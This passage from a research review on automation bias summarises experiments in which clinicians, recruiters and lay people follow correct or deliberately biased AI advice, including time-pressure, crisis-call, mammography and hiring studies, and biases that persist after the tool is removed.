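| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | On request | 74.6% and 72.3% of wrong answers followed | 51.9% and 38.9% correct |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Beside the image | Reliance score of 0.49 and 0.55 | Average error of 11.7 and 12.2 points |
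| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | With the puzzle | 41% and 59% of poor recommendations followed | Score of 0.77 and 0.74 |
| The same experiment | After a first answer | 36% and 44% of poor recommendations followed | Score of 0.79 and 0.76 |

It probably matters whether people see the AI's answer before or after committing to their own. When time runs out, they are left with the AI's answer if it was already on the screen when the clock started, or with their own if they had already committed to one. This fits the larger rise among the alien doctors who saw advice first, and it fits the pathologists, who had the AI's figure in front of them and an opinion of their own from two weeks earlier.

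The effect of time pressure also depends on which stage of the decision is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people made a first judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Less time for the first judgment did not consistently raise reliance on the AI, and less time for the final decision usually reduced it. In the luggage experiments, the limit applied to the inspection, so late advice could make up for a hurried look. This may be why time pressure did no harm there.

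Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgment cannot explain everything, because the luggage screeners who saw advice first showed no sign of deferring more. The difference may come from how long checking takes. People took 86 seconds on average to solve an alien's puzzle without AI or a timer, so the AI's answer was an attractive shortcut when the target was 60 seconds. A screener looks at a bag for a few seconds with or without advice, so accepting the advice saves little time. If so, a deadline raises deference most when checking takes much longer than agreeing. The experiments were not designed to test this, but a study could easily do so by varying the difficulty of checking and the time limit separately.

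Consulting a tool can also take time. The pathologists only had to glance at a number, while people with the chatbot had to open it and read its reply within the same 30 seconds, which may be why they used it slightly less under the limit. A deadline could make people defer more to advice that is already displayed and ask for advice less often.

Letting people choose whether to ask for AI advice does not by itself seem to make them more careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films, with no time limit and AI advice that was usually wrong. When people could request the advice, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 32% to 2%. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, it fell from 35% to 1%. If choice matters under a deadline, the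 more likely reason is that asking takes time.

### How far haste is to blame

There is good evidence that time pressure worsens decisions. It lowered the accuracy of people working without AI in the chatbot, pathology, puzzle and luggage experiments, and a good tool often reduced the loss. The evidence that time pressure makes people defer more to AI is weaker and more conditional. The best support comes from the alien-doctor experiment, but the effect was clear only where the advice came first. Pathologists gave the AI somewhat more weight under time pressure, but it did not overturn their correct judgments more often. In the largest experiment, the direct comparison showed no increase in deference.

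Even with unlimited time, participants who opened the chatbot followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Removing a deadline might therefore not make many more people doubt the tool, though it would give those who do a better chance of finding the right answer.

This suggests that the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names may have deferred just as much with two minutes. But a short review can leave no time for the slower checks that would expose an error, even if it doesn't change how much the reviewer trusts the machine.

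The experiments also differ greatly from such work. Only the pathology study tested professionals on their own task, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists do not normally face a countdown for each image. Their pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and they can decide which ones deserve more time. A queue might therefore do less harm than a countdown, because people can save time on easy cases. Or it might do more harm, because it lasts all day and every careful check delays the next case.

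These studies also do not show how much time is enough. Most compared one time limit with no limit, and the luggage experiments compared two short limits. Thirty seconds is short for a logic puzzle but ample for a glance at an X-ray, so a minimum review time taken from one task would be of little use for another.

The errors in the chatbot, pathology and puzzle experiments also did not affect any particular group of people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure amplified implicit racial bias. If the same happens when people review a tool's advice, time pressure could reduce the share of errors they catch more for some groups than for others, even where it has little effect on how often they defer to the tool overall. Testing this would require an experiment that combines a time limit with advice skewed against one group.

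## Biased advice in crisis calls and hospital diagnosis

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tilted an AI's errors against a group of people, which none of the timed experiments did, but they set no deadline. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online and showed each person eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call was about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Either mistake could hurt someone, since a violent man may attack a medical crew, and a police response may endanger a man who was never violent.

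The researchers varied each man's race and religion at random. The same summary described a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another, and some versions mentioned that he was Muslim. Any consistent difference in how participants treated these men therefore had to come from the stated race or religion, or from advice based on it.

One group decided without AI. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained the biased version to suggest calling the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

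The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means equal treatment. If participants called the police on 30% of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men.

| Comparison | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men and men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
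| Lay people: African-American and white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim men and men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios under biased instructions differ significantly from 1. People who showed no measurable prejudice on their own made discriminatory decisions when given instructions from a biased model, and clinicians did so about as much as lay people. A tool can therefore introduce a bias that its reviewers do not share, and choosing fair-minded reviewers would not prevent it.

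Adam and colleagues are cautious in claiming that participants started out unbiased. Their summaries stated race and religion openly, for instance by saying that a man had not been drinking, as he was a practising Muslim. A name, an accent or a photograph might have triggered prejudices that these statements did not.

### Why the flags had less effect

A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of calling by 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among lay people. A biased flag for violence had no detectable effect on either group, even though it was based on the same model's output as the instruction. The flag also implied the same action, since participants were supposed to call the police only for violent men.

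The likely reason is that the instruction already contained the decision. A participant who saw "risk of violence" still had to decide whether the risk justified calling the police, which meant going back to the summary. Adam and colleagues think the flags gave people enough leeway to correct for the model's faults. This fits the experiment on aircraft icing, in which a wrong diagnosis did less harm when the aid left the response to the pilot.

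But they did not test this explanation, and the two kinds of advice also differed in how often participants saw them. The instruction version gave a recommendation on every call, while the flag version showed nothing when the model favoured medical help. People may give less weight to a missing flag than to an explicit recommendation.

The flags may also have worked partly because people ignored them. Lay people did not significantly follow even the unbiased model's flags. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags (odds ratio 1.57) but disregarded the biased model's, which is more encouraging. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might have trusted a biased model that raised fewer flags.

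The advantage of flags is also less certain for race than for religion. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals shows a clear difference between instructions and flags in the treatment of Muslim men. For African-American men, the intervals overlap substantially, especially among clinicians, so chance could explain the difference.

### Heatmaps that gave the bias away

Regulators had hoped that showing clinicians how a model reached its answer would be a safeguard. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure. They used each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether the cause was pneumonia,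 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

The clinicians diagnosed two patients alone, then six with predictions from an AI model. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six. For the other three, it had one of the biases listed in the study's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. One model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and another did the same with pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A third predicted COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

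Working alone, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The sound model raised this to 75.9%, and the biased models lowered it to 61.7%. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. Accuracy with heatmaps was 77.4% when the model was sound and 63.9% when it was biased. Fatigue cannot easily explain the fall, because although the clinicians always worked alone first, their accuracy rose when the later cases came with sound advice.

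Most of the loss was in specificity, as clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. These were commission errors, and with two of the models they occurred in heavier or older patients. The average may also understate the damage, because clinicians made three judgments about each patient and the planted bias affected only one. If the accuracy figures cover all three, as the published definition suggests, accuracy on the affected diagnosis must have fallen by more than 11.3 points.

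The heatmaps should have made the models' flaws easy to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an X-ray on which a model meant to detect pneumonia highlighted features of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a similar heatmap for heart failure that highlighted body fat.

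To benefit from such a picture, a clinician has to notice that the colour is in the wrong place, realise that the model is judging the patient's age from bone density instead of assessing the lungs, and then discard a confident prediction. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 66.7% of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

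The heatmaps also do not appear to have exposed the bias. They added about 1.5 points with the sound model and 2.2 with the biased ones. If clinicians had used them to detect faulty reasoning, the heatmaps should have helped much more with the biased models than with the sound one.

A heatmap also explains only one prediction at a time. Heart failure is a reasonable diagnosis for many patients with a high body mass index, so a clinician who sees three biased predictions is unlikely to notice that the model gives every such patient the same diagnosis.

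### Mammograms with wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a rating that was presented as an AI system's but had been prepared by the researchers. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

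| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often radiologists chose the correct rating when the AI's was wrong. A radiologist who rejected the AI's rating but chose another wrong one would not count as correct. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), chose a wrong rating for more than half of these mammograms. The least experienced group was also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

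The drop from about 80% to 20% is the difference between inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with good advice and with bad advice. Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so the drop doesn't show how much worse the AI made them. If they would have got 60% right alone, bad advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 points of the drop came from good advice raising it.

A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only seven with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the most experienced it stayed at 19.

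Experience helped in both studies, whereas it had not protected pilots from automation bias or clinicians from the biased police instructions. Experience may help most when it makes a person better at reading the evidence in front of them. A veteran radiologist can recognise a normal blood vessel that the software has marked as an aneurysm, but a career in medicine gives a clinician no special insight into which strangers will become violent. This explanation is tentative, because one study had only five very experienced radiologists and the other had only nine readers in total.

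Radiologists also make omission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinical AI, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and others with ten British breast-screening readers. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly when the AI had marked nothing. This supports the attention account of automation bias, even though the readers had only one task.

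### Doctors with a chatbot

These tools produced a score, a rating or a mark on an image. A language model can also write a fluent argument for a diagnosis, which might make a mistake more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors in Pakistan used a language model in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

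Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were offered the original recommendations. The other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations that were flawed half the time scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If the whole loss in reasoning scores came from the cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

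The doctors had 75 minutes for six patients, far more time per case than participants had in the puzzle and pathology experiments, but ChatGPT's errors still affected their answers. No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap between the groups may again reflect the benefit of good advice. As Sánchez points out, there was also no untrained group, so training may have helped even though it did not make the doctors immune to the errors.

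### Good advice left unused

Algorithm aversion has received less attention in clinical experiments, although five radiology societies mention it alongside automation bias in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. There is a trace of it in the mammography experiment, where radiologists gave the wrong rating to about one in five mammograms that the AI had rated correctly. If the published averages apply to the 40 test images, inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and very experienced ones about 71%, while accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. Some of these rejections may have been ordinary disagreements about difficult images that would have happened whoever gave the advice.

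The best-known example of unused advice is a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the doctors who could use it had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those who could not.

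One possible reason is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be close to algorithm aversion. They may also have anchored on their own early ideas, or asked the model poor questions and so never received its best answers. The trial did not test these explanations, and its results are also compatible with a modest benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 produced a modest improvement.

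Poor questions could also help explain why doctors in Pakistan accepted so many errors while those in Goh's trial gained so little from a good model. The doctors in Pakistan were given finished recommendations, but those in Goh's trial had to get useful answers from GPT-4 themselves.

Clinicians' opinions of AI may also be a poor guide to how they use it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and others, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Adam and colleagues note that experts in the same research could rate machine advice as lower in quality and still make as many errors as non-experts when it was wrong. A hospital therefore could not assume that doctors who say they are sceptical of AI would catch its mistakes.

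### From vignettes to patients

The participants' decisions in these experiments did not affect real emergency calls or patients. Random assignment still gives good evidence that biased instructions changed decisions about crisis calls, but the effect might be larger or smaller in a real emergency. Participants may have checked the advice less than they would at work because nothing was at stake. In the early aviation experiments, people who felt accountable for their use of automation checked it more. But participants may also have been more careful than usual, because they had only a few cases and no queue, and knew they were taking part in research.

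A written case also removes some ways of catching an error, since a real crisis worker can ask the caller another question and a hospital doctor can examine the patient again or order another test. But real emergencies move faster than written cases. Adam and colleagues excluded anyone who completed the survey in under five minutes, or less than 40 seconds per call. This was a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removed the people who decided fastest.

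The mammography experiment's rate of planted errors, 12 in 40, was far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use, according to Sánchez. The effect on the catch rate is unclear. Radiologists who see many mistakes might become suspicious, so they could catch an even smaller share of errors from a tool that is nearly always right.

Field trials have found less sign of harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ significantly. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring, but copied notes would look the same if the chatbot mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway.

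The MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, which included 105,934 women, provides stronger evidence of benefit. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Any automation bias among the readers did not cancel out the tool's benefit. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a place in an image that the reader can quickly check, and less when it offers a conclusion. This has not been tested directly, but it is consistent with the difference between flags and instructions in the crisis-call experiment.

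Some tools in routine use have performed much worse than the Swedish one. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily see how often the model was wrong.

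Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program made Black patients look healthier. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have discovered this bias, because the fault was in what the program had learned to predict.

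## Biased hiring recommendations and biases that outlast the tool

A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time can't easily notice a pattern, just as a doctor can't from one patient's score. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an internal hiring tool that was biased against women. In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey and tests how much human review helps when the software favours one race.

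### Choosing among equally qualified applicants

The 528 participants lived in the United States and took part online. Together they covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and 40 other people had rated their work histories as similarly good. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled their race. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him. Each remaining selection left out one of the four good applicants, so one group always had a majority.

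Participants made their first choice without advice. For the next three, which came in random order, a simulated AI recommended some of the applicants. In the neutral condition it recommended one from each group, and in the severely biased condition it recommended both members of one group and nobody from the other. In the moderately biased condition it favoured one group about three-quarters of the time. The researchers took that rate from tests of three real language models, which preferred white applicants for both kinds of job. They reversed this preference for some participants to see whether people would follow a tool with the opposite bias.

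The table shows how often participants chose a white majority, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

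People given no advice or neutral advice showed no significant racial preference. Biased advice moved people's choices a long way in the direction of the bias. All the changes from the first row were statistically significant except the fall from 41% to 23% for low-status jobs.

The 90% is the share of selections with a white majority, not the share of people chosen for interview who were white. Everyone had to choose three of the four good applicants, so a white majority meant two white men and one non-white man. Without advice, each good applicant had about a 75% chance of an interview for a high-status job, whatever his race. When the tool severely favoured white applicants, a white man's chance rose to about 95% and a non-white man's fell to about 55%. When it moderately favoured them, the chances were about 88% and 63%.

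When the tool was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched its rate, with no significant difference. They cannot have copied the rate deliberately, because each saw moderately biased advice only once. Presumably most people followed the advice they saw, so their combined choices came close to the tool's rate.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes a separate experiment on gender, in which simulated AI advice also shifted people's choices towards or away from stereotypes, depending on how the advice was biased. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with groups twice as large.

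Many participants may not have shown automation bias under the strict definition that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. The applicants were equally good, so following the advice did not lower the quality of their choices, and nothing in the résumés contradicted any single recommendation. Someone who cannot separate four applicants might reasonably let a tool break the tie. But the tool repeatedly broke ties in the same direction, so individually reasonable choices added up to discrimination.

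### People who called the advice unimportant

After the task, participants rated how important the advice had been to their decisions. Those who called it unimportant had mostly ignored severe bias that fitted racial stereotypes by favouring white men for high-status jobs and non-white men for low-status ones. Their choices differed by only 4% on average from choices made without advice. But when equally severe bias ran against the stereotypes, choices among people who called the advice unimportant changed by 49%. People who thought the advice was poor also followed it in some conditions.

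Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. This is plausible, but no participant saw severe bias in both directions, so the comparison is between different people. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, so some may have spotted a crudely stereotyped tool, ignored it and then called it unimportant. In that case, the rating describes what they did but doesn't explain why. The 49% is harder to explain this way. Those people either did not know that the advice had influenced them or did not want to admit it, so an employer could not identify the affected reviewers by asking them.

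The study also varied whether participants took an implicit-association test before or after choosing applicants. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed is supposed to reveal how strongly they link two ideas, here race and social status. Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. For example, their preference for Black applicants for high-status jobs was 13% higher. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers who include such tests in training may reduce bias.

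The evidence for this is thin. The order of the tasks significantly changed how differently people treated high-status and low-status jobs, but no follow-up comparison between individual conditions was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. The 13% is also an average across all kinds of advice, including none, and the paper reports no significant evidence that the test weakened the advice's influence. If a tool already favoured Black applicants for high-status jobs, a shift towards those applicants would bring people's choices closer to the tool's recommendations.

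### How far this applies to recruiters

The participants were not professional recruiters, though many had some hiring experience. Those with more experience did not choose noticeably differently. Participants might have checked the advice more carefully if real jobs had depended on their choices or a manager had asked them to justify a shortlist.

Real applicants also differ in quality. A recruiter who sees that the tool has passed over a clearly better candidate has a reason to overrule it, which these participants never had. The results therefore apply most directly to choices between similarly qualified candidates, which are common when many people apply for one job and are also where discrimination is hardest to prove.

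Other features of the experiment probably made biased advice easier to resist than it would be at work. Participants read the résumés of everyone the tool had rejected. A recruiter with 500 applications and a ranked list may never open those near the bottom, so independent judgment can't help those applicants. The researchers also dropped 345 of 2,300 choices (15%) because they included the unqualified applicant, which may have removed some of the most deferential participants. Someone who accepted the tool's two recommendations without reading the résumés and picked a third person at random would have chosen that applicant a third of the time.

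The four-minute limit gave participants about a minute for each qualified résumé, which the researchers chose to resemble real screening. Everyone had the same limit, so the experiment cannot show whether recruiters who skim more quickly would follow the advice more often. (The researchers also discarded several hundred further choices after finding that they had shown the wrong proportions of neutral and moderate advice to the first participants. This made the estimates less precise but should not have favoured either result.)

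Earlier hiring studies disagree about whether people amplify a tool's bias or reduce it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on advice once they noticed that it was biased. A recruiter who sees dozens of recommendations from the same tool can notice bias more easily than a participant who sees three. But a long run of recommendations could equally lead the recruiter to adopt the tool's bias. Wilson and colleagues' experiment could not test for that because participants always made the choice without advice first.

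### Errors that remained after the tool was switched off

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings commentary by the researchers who ran the hiring study, compares their result with experiments on medical diagnosis and on reading emotions. Those experiments also tested whether people start making the machine's errors on their own.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used an invented disease with a simple rule for diagnosing it. Each image showed a tissue sample made of dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that mostly dark samples were diseased, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice round before continuing. An imaginary AI then labelled each sample positive or negative. It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells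 and 60% light ones. These ten were a little harder to judge than the rest, but people without the AI rarely got them wrong.

Among the 169 students in the first experiment, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, and those without it misjudged 0.7. The second experiment also tested whether the effect persisted. Its 199 participants classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then all of them classified another 25 without it. The third experiment had 197 participants and 40 samples in each phase. One group had the AI only in the first phase, and the other had it only in the second.

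*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three later experiments by the same researchers, designed mainly to test warnings. The groups that received no warning serve as replications of the original result. The table gives the share of errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was switched off | People who had not used the AI |
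|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, first, no warning | 29% | 19% | No such group |
| 2026, second, no warning | about 30% | about 28% | No such group |

In the second experiment of 2023, the AI added about 29 percentage points to the error rate while it was on. After it was turned off, 13 of those points remained, a little under half. In the third experiment, nearly all of the added error remained. Participants knew that the AI was off, and they had shown in practice that they could apply the rule.

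The 2026 results are similarly uneven. Errors fell significantly after the AI was removed in the first experiment but hardly at all in the second. Neither experiment had a group that worked without the AI throughout, so it is unclear exactly how much of the remaining error came from the AI. However, the remaining error rates of 19% and 28% are far above those of people who had not used the AI in 2023. The third experiment did include a group without the AI, and according to its summary, participants who had the AI made more errors than that group even after a warning.

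Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the persistence. People who relied on a tool may need time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from it. If attention were returning slowly, errors should fade over the next few dozen samples, but in the third experiment they did not. The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer and which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its bias in the second experiment and 74% in the third, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had not. Inattention alone would not make people consistently favour the AI's bias on new samples, so at least some participants seem to have learned a rule.

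Working alone first did not protect participants from the AI's mistakes. The group that began without the AI got 93% of the critical samples right, but misjudged 37% of them when they started using it. Over 80% of the participants in that experiment said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. The wide spread of individual scores suggests that a minority of people made most of the errors and that many others resisted the advice completely.

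### Learning a bias from faces and moving dots

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a related effect with different tasks in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

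Fifty new participants then worked with this classifier. For each of 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Their answers were evenly balanced before they started using the classifier, but the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that array, so they cannot have been copying it.

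Both the stronger bias in the classifier's answers and the belief that a machine had produced them seem to have contributed to this effect. In the control conditions, participants who saw other people's answers, and knew it, did not become significantly more biased. When participants saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person, the share rose only to 55%, and it rose to about the same level when they saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. In the experiment by Gaube and others, by contrast, wrong medical advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so the importance of the label may depend on the task.

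In the next experiment, researchers controlled the algorithms' errors. On each trial, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. One algorithm was always correct, one overstated the share by about 25 percentage points, and one was inaccurate in both directions. After 30 trials with each, people's own estimates had moved towards the biased algorithm's, but their overestimate had grown only from 0.6 to 2.7 points. A separate group of 50 worked for longer with only the biased algorithm, and their overestimate reached an average of 5.0 points. The correct algorithm made people more accurate by a comparable amount. Participants believed the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

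In both experiments the AI was still part of the task, so they show that people learn from a biased tool but do not test what happens after it is removed. The third experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. A hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, both before and after some of them looked at these pictures and the rest looked at abstract patterns. Those who saw the pictures chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after, while the others went from 28% to 27%. The viewers did not ask for or receive advice, and each set of pictures was on screen for only a second and a half.

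### How long the effect lasts

None of these experiments tested participants again on a later day. In the diagnosis task, the test without the AI followed immediately in the same session, and in one of the 2026 experiments the whole session took about 14 minutes. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but their data cover only minutes. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether the effect lasts.

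The effect might fade at work, where people sometimes discover their mistakes. The diagnosis task apparently gave no feedback after the practice round, so participants who had picked up a wrong rule could not find out, whereas a doctor sometimes learns that a patient was healthy after all. Recruiters learn much less, because they see how the people they hired turn out but never find out about the people they rejected. The effect could also grow, since a person who uses a tool every day for a year sees far more than 60 examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

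Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Vicente and Matute describe a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model was detecting. A case study cannot rule out other causes, but this one involved professionals doing their own jobs.

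### Why repairing the software may not be enough

If these results carry over to daily work, fixing a biased tool solves only part of the problem. Reviewers who used the old version may keep making its errors, and they can override the repaired version. An auditor who judges the repaired tool by how often reviewers agree with it could conclude that the repair made it worse.

Reviewers' past decisions are a further problem because organisations use them to train new software. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop in which biased outputs shape people's decisions, which then become training data for the next model. An employer that replaced its biased tool with one trained on last year's shortlists would be training the new tool partly on the old one's preferences, even though a human had approved every shortlist.

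The face experiment shows how a small bias in such records can grow. The researchers trained versions of their classifier on answers in which "more sad" was only three percentage points too common. The classifier reproduced the three-point bias when the answers were otherwise accurate, but called every array sad when they were otherwise random. Random answers don't depend on the pictures, so a model makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. Hiring decisions are not random, but recruiters often disagree about the same applicant. The noisier their decisions, the more a model trained on them may exaggerate any bias they share.

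The same learning can also help an organisation. People's own estimates improved when they worked with an accurate algorithm, so reviewers might gradually unlearn a bias by working with a properly repaired tool. The dot experiment hints at this. Participants used the three algorithms in varying order, so many had already worked with the biased one when they used the others, yet average bias with the others was not significantly above its starting level. However, the original shift was only about two points, so any remaining part of it would have been hard to detect.

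People can also mistakenly blame a tool for a bias that its users already had. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. The two patterns of error were already strongly correlated (r = 0.87) before ChatGPT existed, so the forecasters cannot have learned theirs from it. The paper suggests that the models and the people learned the bias from the same public sources, and that the greater danger is a model confirming a mistaken view that someone might otherwise have revised. To tell whether recruiters learned a bias from a tool or already had it, an employer would need records of their choices before the tool arrived, or a comparable group who never used it.

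## Risk scores used by judges, police and child-welfare screeners

Courts and child-welfare agencies sometimes have the records that such an employer would need, either decisions from before a tool arrived or comparable cases that officials decided without it. These records show people doing their own jobs, with real defendants and children. In most of them, officials depart from the tool quite often, though Spanish police appear to be an exception.

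### How a score becomes a recommendation in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the person can leave jail before trial. These terms often include money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

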